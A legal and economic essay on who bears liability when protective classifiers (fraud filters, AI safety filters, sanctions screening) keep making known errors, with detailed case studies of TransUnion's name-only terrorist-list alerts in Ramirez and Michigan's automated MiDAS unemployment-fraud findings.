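# Liability for known errors in deployed protective classifiers

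## Protective classifiers, their errors and the basic law

A protective classifier is a system that sorts cases into risky and not risky, so that someone can block, freeze or investigate the risky ones. Banks run such systems on payments, benefit agencies on claims, child welfare offices on reports of neglect and social media companies on posts. AI companies run them as AI safety filters on what goes into and comes out of their models. All these classifiers make mistakes. Sometimes the people in charge learn that a classifier keeps making the same mistake but leave it running, because the repair would take months or cost a lot, or because switching it off would let real harm through.

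A repeated mistake of this sort is a known error once the developer (whoever builds the classifier) or the deployer (whoever uses it on people) has measured it or heard about it. The legal questions are who bears the loss and what the developer and the deployer must do and say while the error persists. The answers depend largely on how classifiers fail and what it takes to fix them.

### Two kinds of error

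A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier flags. A false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured both in Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. A software company, ImproveIT Solutions, paid for the study. The harmless test messages included banks' genuine warnings about scams and friends' banter about a bet. On English text, the service flagged 88.6% of the harmful messages and 1.3% of the harmless ones. Across all languages, it caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports by third parties that someone else was being harmed. Tuzhykov sent those reports without the settings that the service offers for them, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Even so, a vendor that has read these figures knows about the error.

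Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless cases. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) modelled AI screening of mammograms in a population where 0.8% of women have cancer. A false alarm cost about $1,200 in follow-up care, while litigated cases of missed cancer end in payments averaging close to $1 million. Because so few women have cancer, the most accurate threshold flagged only 0.01% of examinations and found about 1% of the cancers. A threshold chosen to limit the worst losses flagged 15.9% of examinations and found 67% of the cancers, but only about 3% of its flags were correct.

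That last figure results from the rarity of the disease, not from a malfunction. The same effect occurs in fraud detection. Suppose that 0.1% of a million payments, or 1,000, are fraudulent. A filter that catches 95% of the fraud makes 950 correct flags. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest payments, it makes 9,990 wrong ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula, in a study of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. Let π be the base rate (the share of cases that are truly harmful) and LR the likelihood ratio, meaning the share of harmful cases flagged divided by the share of harmless cases flagged. Then:

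share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

For half the flags to be right, LR must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. That is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The payment filter has an LR of 95, so fewer than half its flags are right at either rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly stops one harmless interaction in a thousand. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 47.4% of its interventions are right. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores while keeping the cases in the same order cannot help, because the LR at each corresponding threshold stays the same. Improving precision therefore requires better information about the cases.

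A large number of false positives does not show that anyone was careless. A claimant will usually need to show something more specific, such as a recognisable kind of case that the classifier gets wrong and that the operator could have handled differently. But an operator that knows nine in ten flags are wrong has little excuse for treating a flag as a finding of guilt.

### What retraining involves

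Retraining a classifier means fitting it again on new or relabelled data, then testing and redeploying it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes retraining a filter on the AI model Claude Fable 5 that was blocking too many harmless questions, partly on purpose, as a safety margin. Staff rewrote the rules for what the filter should catch and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the filter, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests while letting more harmless ones through. The work took "several weeks".

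Much of the time and money spent on a classifier can go into labels. In the usual arrangement, which *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) sets out, human experts label examples according to written guidelines and engineers train a model on the result. When the guidelines change, relabelling the old examples is often impractical. Even a small initial set takes considerable labour. For the moderation system in *Case as Judge* (2026), twenty senior moderators labelled the initial cases over five rounds, with a double-blind check on a tenth of the labels in each round. Language models have made labelling much cheaper. A purely human workflow for measuring harmful content takes weeks, while one that uses a language model takes hours, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026).

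The operator then looks for new errors, because a replacement classifier can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Engineers call these failures negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) treats the choice to replace a model as a balance between fewer errors overall and the disruption from new ones. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 3–6% of malicious apps that a detector had caught before an update got past it afterwards. Average accuracy hides these failures because it offsets them against the errors fixed. A training penalty for changing correct answers cut the new failures by up to half. The risk that retraining would create other errors is therefore a respectable reason for delay, but the operator can check it by running the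 old and new versions on the same cases and counting the new failures.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) lists the costs of retraining: computing power and energy, experts to deploy and maintain the model, the collection and cleaning of data, and the higher risk that comes with any new model. Its best schedule minimises the combined cost of retraining and of the mistakes made between retrainings, so each mistake must be given a price. The economic case for liability is that an operator that pays nothing for the losses of wrongly flagged people will set that price too low and retrain too late.

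Some newer designs avoid much of this expense. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a small language model that reads a written policy alongside each post, so a platform can change what the model flags by editing the policy. *Case as Judge* describes a system that compares new posts with a library of past decisions. After a rule change, moderators find the affected cases and correct them. Neither design will help an agency whose fraud score relies on payroll records, and a model can misread a well-written rule. But at least for text moderation, the excuse that an error would take too long to fix is weaker than it was a few years ago.

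### Interim measures

An interim measure is anything that reduces the harm of a known error before retraining is complete. The main ones differ a good deal in who bears the burden.

| Measure | Cost to the operator | Harm that remains or appears |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before a flag takes effect | Wages for each flagged case | Delay, and reviewers' own mistakes |
| Exception rule for the affected kind of case | Some engineering and upkeep | A gap that wrongdoers can learn to use |
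| Higher threshold | Almost nothing | More missed harm |
| Correction layer on top of the classifier | Labelled examples and technical access | Errors unlike those in the examples |
| Milder response, such as a call-back or a less capable service | Staff time and annoyed customers | Some harm gets through |
| Notice and a fast appeal | Staff and sometimes compensation | The loss comes first, and many people never appeal |
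| Switching the classifier off | Nothing to run | Everything the classifier used to stop |

Human review is affordable mainly because it can be selective. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki put the cost of a radiologist's reading of a screening mammogram at $34.93, or $1.75 million a year to read all 50,000. In the payment example, reviewers would check 10,940 flags instead of a million payments, which would cost about $109,000 at $10 a flag. Reviewing flags does not reduce false negatives, because reviewers would never see the 50 frauds that the filter missed.

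Moving the threshold is the cheapest measure, and its benefits are the easiest to overstate. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also modelled a classifier that gets worse with age. They found that resetting its threshold could slow the growth of the worst losses, but only retraining returned them to their original level.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a correction layer that reads an AI safety filter's internal state, estimates the chance that each verdict is wrong, and reverses the verdicts that probably are. They simulated 100 episodes in which a new kind of harmful content entered the traffic. In 79 of them, updating only the correction layer with a limited number of labelled examples brought performance back to within a set tolerance of its old level. The method requires access to the filter's internals, which a deployer that rents a classifier over the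 internet generally lacks. Such a deployer can hire reviewers or write exceptions, but otherwise has to wait for the developer to fix the classifier.

### Four legal routes

Four bodies of law cover most cases in which a known error hurts someone. The law described here is American unless another country is named.

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but nonbinding summary of American law, lists three main factors (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*): how likely the harm was, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. A known error is foreseeable almost by definition, so the dispute shifts to how burdensome prevention would have been and whether the error caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

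Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that a defect can lie in manufacture (a bottle explodes because of a hairline crack), in design or in a missing warning. A classifier that errs while working as its developer built it has a design problem, and most American courts judge design by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes that approach as closer to negligence than to strict liability. A claim also succeeds only if the court accepts that software is a product, which Sharkey thinks courts should do for AI because of the scale of the harm it can cause. The European Union has extended strict liability to software by directive. Product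 claims typically concern injury or damaged property, whereas a person whom a classifier wrongly flags has more often lost money, time or a benefit.

Product law offers little support for requiring a developer to retrain a classifier. Sharkey points to the Restatement's duty to warn after a sale, which arises when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk. But Bexis (2024), on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device makers, collects decisions that reject a duty to recall. In *Jablonski v. Ford Motor Co.* the Illinois Supreme Court held that a duty to recall comes only from a statute, a regulation or the manufacturer's own undertaking, and Illinois does not require warnings after a sale either. Retraining looks rather like a recall. A claimant could reply that those cases concern cars and other goods that had left the maker's hands, while a developer that hosts its own classifier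 produces a new decision every time it runs. That seems the better view for hosted systems, though it would not cover a developer that sold a copy and had no further involvement.

Where a statutory duty exists, its breach is simpler to prove. The claimant shows that the operator did not do something a legislature or regulator required, such as checking a record or correcting it by a deadline. Some duties begin when a company learns of a problem. Sharkey cites the federal rule that drug makers must revise a label "as soon as there is reasonable evidence" linking the drug to a serious hazard. But a statute covers only the conduct it names, and some statutes leave enforcement to a regulator, so the injured person cannot sue.

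Immunity defeats a claim regardless of fault. Section 230, a federal statute, shields websites from liability for what their users post, and governments are immune from many suits over their own acts. No such statute covers software in general. Hyperdimensional notes that software makers have relied instead on licence terms that disclaim all liability. Such a disclaimer is an agreement with the customer. When a bank's filter blocks a person's payment, that person usually has no agreement with the firm that built the filter.

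### The Hand formula

The best-known test of how much precaution reasonable care requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether that absence was careless. Hand made liability depend on whether the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and left open whether the same was true at night.

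The probability of harm, P, is guesswork for most accidents, but when an error is known, the operator can often count the people it harms. Suppose an error costs 500 people a month $1,000 each. Retraining would cost $2 million and take six months. Human review would cost $100,000 a month and prevent 80% of the harm.

| | Harm per month | Review per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
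| Review | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| After retraining | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Review is due at once because it costs $100,000 a month and prevents $400,000 of harm. Retraining is harder to justify. Without review, the new classifier saves $500,000 a month once deployed and pays for itself in four months. With review in place, it saves only $200,000 a month and takes ten months to pay for itself. If the operator already plans to replace the system a year from now, a retrained classifier would be in use for only six months. It would then save $3 million without review, which exceeds its $2 million price, but only $1.2 million with review. An effective stopgap therefore weakens the case for a lasting repair. If the retrained classifier also introduced new errors costing $100,000 a month, it would take twenty months to pay for itself with review in place.

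Meanwhile, people still suffer $100,000 of harm a month. Under negligence, an operator that has hired its reviewers and has no duty yet to retrain has met its legal duty, and the people whom the reviewers fail to help bear their own losses. Under a truly strict rule, the operator would have to compensate them.

The arithmetic also depends on whose costs are counted. A higher threshold costs the operator almost nothing, but it exposes more people to fraud, and a calculation that omits their losses will set the threshold too high. Some scholars object to adding up different people's losses at all. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, proposes comparing burdens and losses in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss. In the example, the result depends on who bears the $2 million bill.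 One person's $1,000 loss is small compared with the whole bill if a single firm bears it, but large compared with the $2 each customer would pay if the firm spread it over a million customers.

A court may also hold this sort of calculation against the company that made it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the California case about the Ford Pinto, the court found substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for safety because Ford could have corrected the car's hazardous design at minimal cost but put off doing so after weighing lives and injuries against profits. An operator that calculates that $100,000 of review would prevent $400,000 of harm, and then hires no reviewers, creates much the same kind of evidence.

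## TransUnion's terrorist-list alert

TransUnion is one of the three big American credit bureaus, which sell lenders reports on people who apply for credit. In September 2002 it began offering an optional alert for applicants whose names resembled an entry on a sanctions list published by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The list covers terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. Lenders that deal with a listed person risk civil and criminal penalties, so they had reason to pay for an automatic check.

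The alert was very simple for a protective classifier. It matched people by name alone, and TransUnion could have fixed its false positives by comparing one more field, with no model to retrain. The company still kept selling name-only alerts for years after a jury, a federal appeals court and the Treasury had all found fault with them.

### Matching on names

A car buyer's credit application typically includes a name, address, social security number and date of birth. According to the federal magistrate judge in the main lawsuit, *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (Corley, 2014), TransUnion searched the sanctions data using only the first and last name, even when it had a birth date or an address, and put an alert on the report without any further check.

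TransUnion licensed the search software, along with a formatted copy of the list, from a company called Accuity. An Accuity executive describes the method in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Sergio L. Ramirez, Joint Appendix, Volume I* (2021), a volume of evidence from the same case. For each listed person, the software generated short phrases, such as the first name with a surname. It returned a hit whenever an applicant's name contained the words of one of those phrases in any order. One man on the list was Sergio Alberto Ramirez Rivera. An applicant named Sergio Ramirez or Sergio Rivera would match him, because the software accepted either surname.

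TransUnion told the Treasury that fewer than 0.5% of searches produced a hit. Even at that rate, most alerts can still be false, because listed people are extremely rare among car buyers. If one applicant in a million were on the list and the software caught every one, ten million searches with a 0.5% hit rate would produce 50,000 alerts, of which ten would be right. The real results may have been worse. In an order after the trial in *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, Corley (2017) noted that TransUnion could not identify a single alert that had correctly flagged someone on the list. TransUnion did not follow up its alerts, so it might not have heard of a true match, but the trial evidence also showed that none of the more than 8,000 people in the lawsuit was on the list.

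TransUnion often already held the birth dates that could have ruled out false matches.

### From Cortez to Ramirez

In May 2005, TransUnion wrote to Sandra Cortez, a Colorado woman born in 1944, that it had finished investigating a dispute she had submitted. The enclosed credit report did not mention the sanctions list. In June, a Subaru dealer's copy of her report carried an alert matching her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian born in 1971. That report showed both birth dates. Cortez sued in October.

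TransUnion's main defence was that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal statute governing credit bureaus, did not apply to the alert. Its lawyers had taken that view when the product launched, according to a former product manager's testimony in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Sergio L. Ramirez, Joint Appendix, Volume II* (2021). TransUnion therefore did not show consumers their alerts or let them dispute the alerts under the Act. The trial court was the first to hold that the Act applied to a product of this kind, and a jury found for Cortez in April 2007.

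The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Philadelphia, upheld the verdict in August 2010, along with $100,000 in punitive damages. In its opinion, which Corley quotes, the court said TransUnion should have been, "at the very least, comparing birth dates when they are available", and called its failure to take such care "reprehensible".

The Treasury had been complaining too. Its officials met TransUnion in 2007 and corresponded with the company in 2008. On 27 October 2010 OFAC's director wrote that lenders and consumers were still reporting problems, and warned that a screening product without "rudimentary checks to avoid false positive reporting" could harm innocent customers. TransUnion replied on 7 February 2011 that it already did more than rudimentary checks, for example by discarding hits based on an initial and a surname, and that an Accuity upgrade due later that year would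 let it compare birth dates.

Twenty days after that reply, Sergio Ramirez, a commercial painter, went with his wife to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California. They had agreed on a price when the salesman ran a credit check and said the dealership could not sell Ramirez a car because he was on a terrorist list. TransUnion's report matched Ramirez, who was born in 1976, with two men born in 1951 and 1964. The dealer also obtained a report from Experian, a rival bureau, and ran a separate sanctions check that day, and neither showed a match. Ramirez testified that the salesman refused when he asked him to check again. His wife bought the car in her own name.

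A TransUnion employee then told Ramirez by phone that he had no alert. The company mailed him a copy of his file with no alert in it, then a separate letter telling him, "as a courtesy", that his name was a potential match. The letter did not explain how to dispute this. Ramirez cancelled a family trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer, and on 16 March he sent TransUnion a handwritten note asking to be taken off the list. TransUnion removed the alert six days later.

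TransUnion did the same, after a manual review, for everyone who disputed an alert. An individual case was therefore easy to correct once the person knew about the error and whom to ask. But few people disputed their alerts. TransUnion counted about 493 disputes between February 2010 and August 2012, although it sent letters like Ramirez's to more than 8,000 people in seven months of 2011 alone.

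### What a better match required

In 2011, a TransUnion project team worked out a better rule after examining a sample of hits for ways to remove false ones. In its first analysis, the team recommended dropping a hit if any part of the two names conflicted, such as the middle names. It advised against using birth dates because no such rule "would remove only False Positives", meaning that any birth-date test might also let a listed person through.

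After a meeting with the company's lawyers, a revised version dated 26 July 2011 added a birth-date test anyway. If both birth dates were available and the years were more than ten apart, TransUnion would discard the hit. The wide margin left some room for wrong or approximate dates. The rule would have prevented the alerts on both Cortez and Ramirez. Cortez and the woman she supposedly matched were born 27 years apart, and Ramirez was 25 years younger than one of his supposed matches and 12 years younger than the other.

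TransUnion already had most of what the birth-date test needed. It asked lenders for birth dates, though it did not require them for most products, and the Treasury's list gave birth dates for many of the people on it. The team designed the test to run after Accuity's software had returned its hits, so the software did not need to change. Accuity's executive also testified that customers could write their own rules for sorting hits before autumn 2010, when, as far as the executive could recall, Accuity first discussed such rules with TransUnion. That testimony is hard to reconcile with TransUnion's suggestion to the Treasury that it was waiting for an upgrade. A smaller change had taken nine days. TransUnion asked Accuity on 31 January 2011 to stop treating nicknames as matches, such as Bob for Robert, and the new file arrived on 9 February.

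The risk of missing a listed person deserves some weight, because a lender that misses a real match can face penalties. TransUnion also told the Treasury that some lenders' examiners and auditors wanted more transactions flagged. But TransUnion matched on names alone only for this alert. To attach a debt or court record to someone's report, it also required an address, a birth date or a social security number. Its head of product development, Michael O'Connell, agreed under oath that matching on names alone would be inappropriate for every other kind of credit data.

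The better explanation for the delay is probably that the errors harmed the applicants who were wrongly flagged, not the lenders who bought the alert. The lenders feared missing a match. Until the Cortez litigation, TransUnion also believed that it had no legal duty to those applicants to make this product accurate. Corley found that after losing that case, TransUnion considered neither changing its supplier nor suspending sales.

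TransUnion changed what it told consumers before it changed the matching. From January 2011, people who asked for their files received the separate letter. After 26 July, the alert came in the same envelope as the credit report, and from September consumers could see it online. TransUnion had maintained that a combined disclosure was technologically infeasible, but it solved the problem in about six months and never sought outside help.

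TransUnion took much longer to improve its matching. In December 2013, more than three years after the Third Circuit's ruling, O'Connell testified that TransUnion did nothing beyond matching names to make sure that its alerts concerned people on the list. O'Connell had learned that year of an Accuity product that could compare several identifiers, but considered its scoring too complex and doubted that it would reduce false matches. That may have been a fair criticism of the product, but it does not explain why TransUnion had not adopted its own ten-year rule.

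### Accuracy, disclosure and wilfulness

The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposed three duties that mattered here. A bureau preparing a report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". When consumers ask for their files, it must clearly and accurately disclose everything in them. It must also include a summary of the consumer's rights with each written disclosure. The accuracy duty requires reasonable conduct, as negligence law does, but Congress specified maximum possible accuracy as the goal.

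Consumers can recover their actual losses if a bureau's breach was careless, but these are hard to prove for someone who has suffered mainly worry and embarrassment. If the breach was wilful, they can recover between $100 and $1,000 each without proving any financial loss, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Ramirez's case therefore depended on showing that TransUnion's breach was wilful.

In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a breach is wilful if the company knows it is violating the Act or is reckless about whether it is. A company is reckless if it runs a risk of violating the law that is substantially greater than the risk in a merely careless reading of the statute. It is not reckless if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear provision and no legal authority contradicts that reading, even if a court later disagrees.

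For its breach to be wilful, TransUnion had to know, or recklessly ignore, not only that most of its alerts were wrong but also that selling them was likely to violate the Act. TransUnion knew this from the Cortez ruling. It argued that only a controlling precedent, or an overwhelming body of decisions elsewhere, could make a breach wilful. Cortez was a Third Circuit decision, which does not bind courts in California, where Ramirez sued. Corley rejected the argument in March 2017 because a federal court had already told TransUnion that its reading of the statute was wrong, and she thought the reading unreasonable in any case.

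TransUnion's other defence was that an alert only identified a possible match, which the lender was supposed to check. This had some support in Treasury guidance, which told financial institutions to compare a hit with everything they knew about the customer, and in TransUnion's contracts, which forbade lenders to turn anyone down solely because of an alert. After the Cortez ruling, the company also added the word "potential" before "match". At trial, its lawyer compared the alert to an email spam filter, which holds back a message without accusing the sender of anything.

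The Third Circuit had already held that a bureau's private contracts with its customers could not alter its duties under federal law, and that "maximum possible accuracy" requires more than allowing for the possibility that a report is accurate. Corley applied that reasoning to the new wording. A report violates the Act if it is misleading enough to affect credit decisions, and a jury could find "potential match" misleading when nobody flagged had ever turned out to be on the list. If TransUnion had checked birth dates, the people in the lawsuit might not have been even potential matches. The report that the Nissan dealer received also did not contain the word "potential".

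The possible-match defence amounts to a claim that human review was already in place as an interim measure. It nominally was, but TransUnion had left the review to car dealers and other lenders, whose own risk lay in approving a listed person. Ramirez's dealer refused to sell to him even though other checks had returned two clear results and he had asked for another look. A developer that relies on its customers to catch a known error needs some evidence that they do catch it. The spam filter comparison also works better for a filter whose users can see what it has held back, and TransUnion did not tell consumers about their alerts until 2011.

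### The verdict and who could collect it

Corley allowed Ramirez to sue on behalf of everyone to whom TransUnion had sent the separate letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. The limits were partly practical, since TransUnion could not readily identify the people who had asked for their files in the preceding months, and someone who had never asked for a file would not have received the letter.

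In June 2017 the jury found all three breaches wilful. It awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, a total of about $60 million. Corley upheld the award, largely because of what TransUnion did after it was warned. It kept the matching method that the Third Circuit had condemned, added one word, and wrongly assured the Treasury that its letters told consumers how to have an alert blocked. Corley also noted O'Connell's testimony that the people TransUnion had falsely flagged had "benefitted" from the product.

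In February 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 per class member, four times the statutory award. It affirmed the rest of the judgment, over a partial dissent.

By then the main dispute was over who had been injured. The US Constitution allows federal courts to hear a claim only if the claimant has standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016) the Supreme Court held that a breach of the Act does not always cause such an injury, and gave a wrong postal code as an example. Corley thought it enough that Ramirez himself had been harmed, and added that being linked to terrorism by an alert put every class member at real risk. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the Ninth Circuit held instead that every class member needed standing to recover damages, but found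 that all 8,185 had it because of that risk.

In June 2021, the Supreme Court reversed that finding by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion asked whether each person's injury closely resembled a harm that courts had traditionally recognised. The closest match was defamation, which requires the defendant to communicate the damaging statement to someone else. Both sides had agreed that TransUnion sent alerts on 1,853 class members to potential lenders during the seven months. Those people had standing to sue over accuracy, but the other 6,332 did not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. The majority compared such an alert to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

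The risk that TransUnion would send those alerts later did not change the result. The majority held that a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent that harm, but supports damages only if the harm occurs or the risk itself causes some other concrete injury. The class had proved neither. Only Ramirez had standing on the two disclosure claims, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened the letters or been confused or misled by them.

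Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that violating a right Congress has given an individual should be enough for a lawsuit. Justice Elena Kagan, also dissenting, saw nothing speculative about a company that sells credit reports selling these ones. The figures both sides agreed on support her view, since TransUnion had sent out alerts on 23% of the class in only seven months. But they do not show which of the others would eventually have been harmed, and the majority required proof of harm for each person who was to be paid.

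The ruling changed the stakes more than the cut in punitive damages had:

| Award | Each person | All 8,185 people | The 1,853 whose alerts reached lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, 2017 | $7,337.30 | $60.1 million | $13.6 million |
| After the Ninth Circuit's reduction, 2020 | $4,921.10 | $40.3 million | $9.1 million |

The case went back to the lower courts, and the parties settled in 2022 for about $9 million, close to the last figure in the table.

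Under this ruling, a company can wilfully break a federal accuracy law, flag thousands of people as possible terrorists and owe most of them nothing in federal court. Congress cannot solve this just by setting a fixed sum for each breach, because the Act already did that. Those who cannot recover damages there include anyone whose false flag is stored but never used, and anyone who learns of the flag and corrects it before a lender sees it. Withholding doubtful flags is therefore a valuable interim measure for the operator, because it prevents both the harm and the liability, but the operator has less incentive to correct the underlying records.

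People whose flags were sent to someone still have to prove it, and the operator usually holds the evidence. When Ramirez's lawyers asked how many class members' alerts TransUnion had sold, the company objected that staff would have to go through some 9,000 records by hand. It could not say how long that would take, and Corley ordered it to answer. The 1,853 people had standing because of that count. If TransUnion had kept poorer sales records, or Corley had accepted the objection, some of them might have been unable to show that they had been harmed.

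Consumers may be able to avoid the federal Constitution's standing rule by suing under the Act in state courts, which, as Thomas pointed out, are not bound by it. But state law may also require a concrete injury, as a California appeals court held for a claim under the same Act in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022).

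## Fraud filters for unemployment benefits in Michigan and California

TransUnion sold its alerts to lenders, who then decided whether to turn an applicant away. In two later cases, the operator itself acted on the flags. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find that people had obtained benefits by fraud, then demanded the money back with penalties. Bank of America, which paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for California and eleven other states, used an automated filter to reject customers' reports of theft and freeze their accounts.

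Both operators cut off money that unemployed people were living on. A federal statute specified what the bank had to do whenever a customer reported an error, but people in Michigan had to rely mainly on their constitutional rights, against a government with broad immunity.

### How MiDAS produced findings of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could take a case from first suspicion to a finding of fraud without any employee looking at it. The software compared claims with employers' wage reports and other records. If they differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system entered a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

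Some mismatches came from how MiDAS calculated weekly wages. When an employer had reported only a quarterly total, the software spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks on benefits. Agency records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete data.

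In the last step, the agency treated a mismatch and an unanswered form as proof of intent, a problem that better data would not have fixed. Fraud means deliberate deception, and a mismatch shows only that two records differ. Honest mistakes are common in benefit claims. In 2020 they accounted for 78% of Michigan's improper benefit denials, the highest rate in the country, according to the news site Bridge Michigan.

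When the agency found fraud, it could add a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and collect by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. An alleged overpayment of $1,800 could become a $9,000 debt. Theresa Martin, who had drawn benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express, a regional newspaper, that she got a bill in the mail for almost that much. She was innocent, and the state later cleared her.

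### The review and the earlier warnings

MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud during the period. In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

That percentage does not hold for all the cases. In May 2017 the agency reported on a further group of about 28,000 in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. By August it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people penalized for fraud had not appealed, and had reversed about 44,000, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). If the 62,000 include the first 22,427 cases, the agency reversed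 nearly 60% of the rest. Even the lowest of these rates is far too high for a system that issued legal findings of fraud.

Officials could have found the problem much earlier by looking at the agency's appeals. The state auditor reported in February 2016 that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so officials had some reason to discount that figure, but hardly enough to be reassured by it. In April 2015, claimants also filed a federal lawsuit over the automated findings. Later that year the agency began requiring employees to review and issue fraud findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

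The automatic findings continued for almost two years partly because bad notices suppressed complaints. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The agency had also bought a system meant to run without human oversight, and reviewing every case would have meant paying for staff. False findings also brought in revenue, which gave the agency less reason to look for them. According to MIRS News Service, the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Some of that growth must predate MiDAS, and it does not prove that anyone kept the system running for the money.

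Steve Gray, who exposed MiDAS's flaws as an advocate for claimants and became the agency's director in 2019, blamed policy for the low share of jobless people receiving benefits in Michigan. He told Bridge Michigan that it was "baked into the system". Michigan had tightened eligibility two years before MiDAS launched, which gives his view some support. But this is a critic's interpretation of the politics, and the faulty data import looks more like incompetence.

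At $100 a case, human review of all 53,633 cases would have cost about $5.4 million, far less than the $20.8 million the agency eventually had to refund. The refund figure excludes the damage to people's credit, the legal fees and the months of worry.

After the agency ended automatic findings in 2015, most people who had not appealed still had a fraud finding against them until it worked through the old cases in 2016 and 2017. The agency's announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), describes an agreement in the federal lawsuit to revise its forms and keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. MiDAS remained in use, with employees reviewing its fraud cases, and the state did not award the $78 million contract to replace it until November 2022. Ending automatic findings, an interim measure that the agency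 could have adopted at the start, had fixed most of the problem seven years earlier.

### Who paid in Michigan

The $20.8 million in refunds came partly from the penalty and interest fund, which held money the agency had collected from people it accused, and partly from the unemployment trust fund, which comes from taxes on employers. The refunds returned only what the agency had taken and did not compensate anyone for an eviction or a bankruptcy that followed.

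People had to sue for compensation, but a state agency is normally immune from negligence claims over its administrative mistakes. The claimants in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* relied instead on the Michigan constitution, which forbids the state to take property without due process of law. They argued that the agency had seized their wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a chance to respond.

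The Michigan Supreme Court first ruled on the case in 2019, holding that the short deadline for bringing a claim against the state ran from the date the agency took the money, not from the date it issued the fraud notice. Otherwise, people who had never seen the notice could have missed the deadline before they knew they had a claim. In July 2022 the court held by four votes to three that people can recover damages from the state for a violation of this kind. The state settled that autumn for $20 million.

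*Bauserman* gives people in Michigan a narrow way around immunity. It concerns constitutional violations, so proof that a classifier is often wrong is not enough by itself. Claimants need to show that the agency took something from them without fair procedure. An agency with an equally inaccurate system could have a better defence if it sent clear notices, waited for answers and held hearings before collecting.

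### The claims against officials and vendors

Another group of claimants sued in federal court, where states are generally immune from claims for damages. The defendants were agency officials and three companies involved in MiDAS: Fast Enterprises, which supplied the main software; SAS Institute, an analytics company; and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy.

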